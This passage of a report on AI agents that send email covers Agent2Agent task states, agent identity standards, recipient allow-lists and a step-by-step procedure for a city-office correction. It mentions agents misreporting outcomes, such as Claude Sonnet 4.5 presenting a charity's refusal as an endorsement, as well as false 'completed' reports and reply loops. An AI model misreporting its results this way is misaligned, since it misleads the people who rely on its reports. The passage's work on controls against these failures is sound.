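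Jay takes a milder view and would accept one relevant message from an agent that identifies itself as one. The email should name the public source that led to it, make a specific offer, and avoid flattery and false urgency. The agent should then stop unless the person replies. Jay adds that an agent should write only to people whom its owner would have contacted personally. Only this last restriction limits the number of suitable recipients.

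Even if each agent sends only one good message, the messages add up. If 100 agents each send a relevant email in a week, and each email takes a minute to judge, the recipient loses 100 minutes even though every sender followed the rules. Kgomo thinks better writing makes this worse. A recipient can dismiss a generic pitch after half a sentence, but has to think about a plausible criticism of their own project.

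Kgomo therefore starts from the recipient's attention and proposes that an agent's right to contact someone should depend on a verifiable account of its authority. The recipient could see that an agent is writing, for whom, what it may do, and how to reach someone who can stop it. A label such as "Sent by an AI agent on iLands" provides only some of this information. Kgomo also describes an email to the philosopher Toby Ord from "Sam Ellis", a self-described AI journalist. The email mentions a human who reviews what Sam Ellis publishes, but that doesn't mean a human approved the email itself.

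Willison's and Jay's rules both rely on senders to restrain themselves. Recipients can limit the volume of mail only by filtering it, and Jay expects them to use agents for that too, so one agent would send a pitch and another would decline it without either owner's involvement. These agents would need a stopping rule as much as two ticketing systems do.

The dispute matters less for a request like the Mill Lane correction. A records office exists to take such requests, and the resident herself decided to make this one, although she did not decide to send each follow-up.

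### Task states in Agent2Agent

Agent2Agent, which Google released in April 2025, is an open protocol that lets agents from different makers give each other tasks and return results. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, dates the final text of version 1.0 to 12 March 2026, and MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* (2026) still list that version for a 2 November release.

Every task has a state in a fixed field, so the agent that asked doesn't have to infer it from prose. These are the states, apart from "unspecified", which stands for an unknown one:

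| State | Meaning | Nearest equivalent at the records office |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | The other agent has acknowledged the task | A receipt with a ticket number |
| Working | The other agent is processing it | A clerk has started on the request |
| Input required | It needs more information | "Please send proof of residence" |
| Authentication required | It needs proof of identity or access | "Please log in to confirm who you are" |
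| Completed | It reports success | "I have changed the entry" |
| Failed | It reports an error | "We could not find this record" |
| Cancelled | Work stopped before completion | The resident withdraws the request |
| Rejected | It declined the task | "We cannot accept this request" |

Google Cloud's *REST Resource* defines "submitted" as successfully submitted and acknowledged, which distinguishes receipt from a result. That distinction would prevent some misread acknowledgements, though probably not the one in the AI Village, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 understood that Heifer had declined and still presented the refusal as an endorsement.

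The task states "completed", "failed", "cancelled" and "rejected" are final. An agent that sends a message to a task in one of these states gets an error, so a note of thanks cannot reopen it. This stops agents from looping on a finished task, but two agents could still keep each other busy with new tasks, because a message that doesn't refer to an old task can start another.

An agent can also look up a task's state without writing a message. If a city offered this, an agent that checked every half hour would use a little computing power and none of the clerks' time.

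The main weakness is that "completed" is only the other agent's claim. Agent2Agent assumes that neither side can see the other's tools, memory or plans, so the asking agent learns nothing about the system of record unless it checks there itself. A team at the data company Eon found a related gap when it moved three specialist agents behind the protocol. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, the team reports that Agent2Agent carried neither the identity of the person asking nor enough information about sources for a second person to check an answer. The team would still choose the protocol again.

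Developers have tested Agent2Agent more than most of the proposals for agent mail, but mainly for compatibility. Quarkus' *A2A Java SDK 1.0.0.Final Released* describes a kit that runs predefined scenarios to check whether implementations follow the protocol. An agent that falsely reported a task as "completed" in the correct format could pass these checks.

Estimates of A2A's reach depend on whether one counts backers or users. *A New Chapter for A2A* (A2A Protocol, 2026) says more than 150 organisations back the protocol, while *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) finds only 5 of 22 AI firms using it. A city office with a mailbox and a ticketing system probably offers nothing like it, so a resident's agent would have to work out the state of a request from ordinary email.

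### Identity, permitted recipients and flagged replies

Kgomo's verifiable account of authority would need a technical way to tie an agent to a person. NIST began work on this in February 2026 with its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), which consists of voluntary guidelines to inform industry standards, support for open protocols, and research into how agents can prove their identity. The centre in charge has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the name used in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026).

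The work is still at an early stage. In the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST asks the public how organisations might identify agents. In *Back to the Future*, NIST recommends that an agent have its own identifier and credentials, tied to its user's identity, instead of using the user's password. It concedes that this is harder for consumer services, which may be unable to tell an agent from its user. Booth (2026) continued the series in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

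None of this is yet a rule for email. With such a rule, Stockholm's licensing officials might have seen that a program had written to them under an employee's name. But identifying the sender would not prevent a misread receipt or a loop between two agents.

A simpler control is a list of people the agent may write to. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes an agent system whose email component has a fixed list of this kind, which the system's model-based safety checks cannot override. Separate rules block passwords and internal system details from going out, and a model scores each use of the email tools against stricter thresholds than usual. The email component also stops after six turns by default, but this limit applies only within a single run.

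In the Mill Lane example, a list with only the records office and the resident on it would block a premature complaint to the mayor, but it would also block a sensible email to the deputy named in an out-of-office note until the resident added that address. The list doesn't limit how often the agent writes to a permitted address. Brady ran one copy of Springdrift for 23 days with one operator and calls the evidence anecdotal, so it can illustrate the design but doesn't measure how many bad emails such a list prevents.

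Long, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoubleAgents*, tried a different control, which acts on replies. They built a tool that arranges speakers for a seminar. The organiser writes policies, such as waiting two days before a follow-up, and approves or changes each plan and email that the agent proposes. If a reply falls outside the policies, for instance because a speaker needs a visa letter or suggests somebody else, the tool flags it and prompts the organiser to decide what to do.

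Ten people used the tool in a two-day laboratory study in which a language model played the speakers, and two organisers used it for real. The laboratory participants hesitated to delegate at first but relied on the agent more as they went on. This result concerns trust and doesn't show how many unusual replies the tool missed. People might also approve more readily because they have stopped reading closely. The tool is especially likely to miss an acknowledgement of receipt that it misreads as agreement, because it would then have no reason to flag the reply as unusual.

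### A procedure for the city-office example

The six steps below combine the mail standards, trials and proposals described so far. Nobody has tested them together, and the time and message limits in the example are only reasonable guesses.

| Step | Failure it mainly stops | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Classify each reply by what set it off, and treat an unclear one as a receipt | Misread acknowledgement | Some real agreements count as receipts for a while |
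| Advance the task only on evidence that fits the new state | Misread acknowledgement, false completion | More tasks stay open with an unknown result |
| Wait out the stated response time | Early escalation, repeated reminders | A forgotten request goes unnoticed for longer |
| Cap the messages in each thread | Reply loop | A useful exchange may stop halfway |
| Check the system of record | False completion | Access, fees or the user's own time |
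| Hand over to a named person | Failure to escalate, escalation to the wrong body | Interruptions, and approval without reading if there are many |

Before writing to the city, the agent records that the register needs to show 21 Mill Lane and that it will hand over to the resident. It also asks her whether she needs the correction by a certain date. If that date is very close, she should phone at once instead of waiting for the agent.

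The agent sends its email on Monday and gets a receipt with ticket number 48213. In its notes, it marks the task "submitted", Agent2Agent's term, and copies the sentence about five working days word for word, so that a later summary is less likely to present the target as a promise. It doesn't reply to the receipt or to the clerk's out-of-office note. If no receipt had come by Tuesday, it would have checked for a bounce and then sent the request once more, at the risk of opening a second case.

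The five working days end on the following Monday. Until then, the agent checks the date against its notes each time its timer fires, and sends nothing. Waiting is fairly safe because the receipt confirms that the request arrived. It doesn't guarantee that anyone will open the case, and if nobody does, the resident loses a week.

On the second Tuesday the agent checks the register and finds 12 Mill Lane. It sends one reminder in the same thread, with the ticket number, asking whether the entry has changed and whether the office needs a document from the resident. The support bot replies that it has forwarded the message to the right team. That reply alone doesn't show that the case has progressed, so the agent leaves the task at "submitted".

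If the bot instead cited a rule, for example that the city corrects addresses only in January, the agent would look for that rule on the city's website. If it found nothing, or found a page that contradicted the rule, it would report the claim to the resident as unconfirmed. This check takes a few minutes and would have helped in both the Air Canada and Cursor cases.

The agent has now sent two messages, which is its cap. It has to count them by office and subject, not by ticket number, or it would miss a loop like BitGo's. A question from a clerk should raise the cap, or the agent would stop replying just when somebody was helping. But an agent could mistake a bot like Sam for a clerk, so there should also be an absolute limit of perhaps six messages.

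When the agent has reached the cap and the register hasn't changed, it writes to the resident. It gives her the ticket number and tells her when the city received the request, that the register still shows number 12, and that a reminder brought only an automatic reply. It suggests that she call the office and gives her the phone number. The procedure needs a particular person who has agreed to be asked, because the agents in the AI Village asked for any human helper and nobody came.

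So far the procedure has interrupted her once, not counting the question at the start. An owner who shares Willison's view could also approve both emails before the agent sends them, which would add two interruptions. That is manageable for one address but much less so for a company whose agents handle hundreds of requests a day.

When the closure notice arrives, the agent takes it to mean only that the ticket is closed, and checks the register again without sending the ticketing system a thank-you. If the entry shows 21 Mill Lane, perhaps because the resident's call got through to a clerk, the task is complete. If it still shows number 12, the agent tells her that the city closed the case without making the correction and asks whether she wants it reopened. If the agent cannot see the register, it suggests that she ask the city for an extract.
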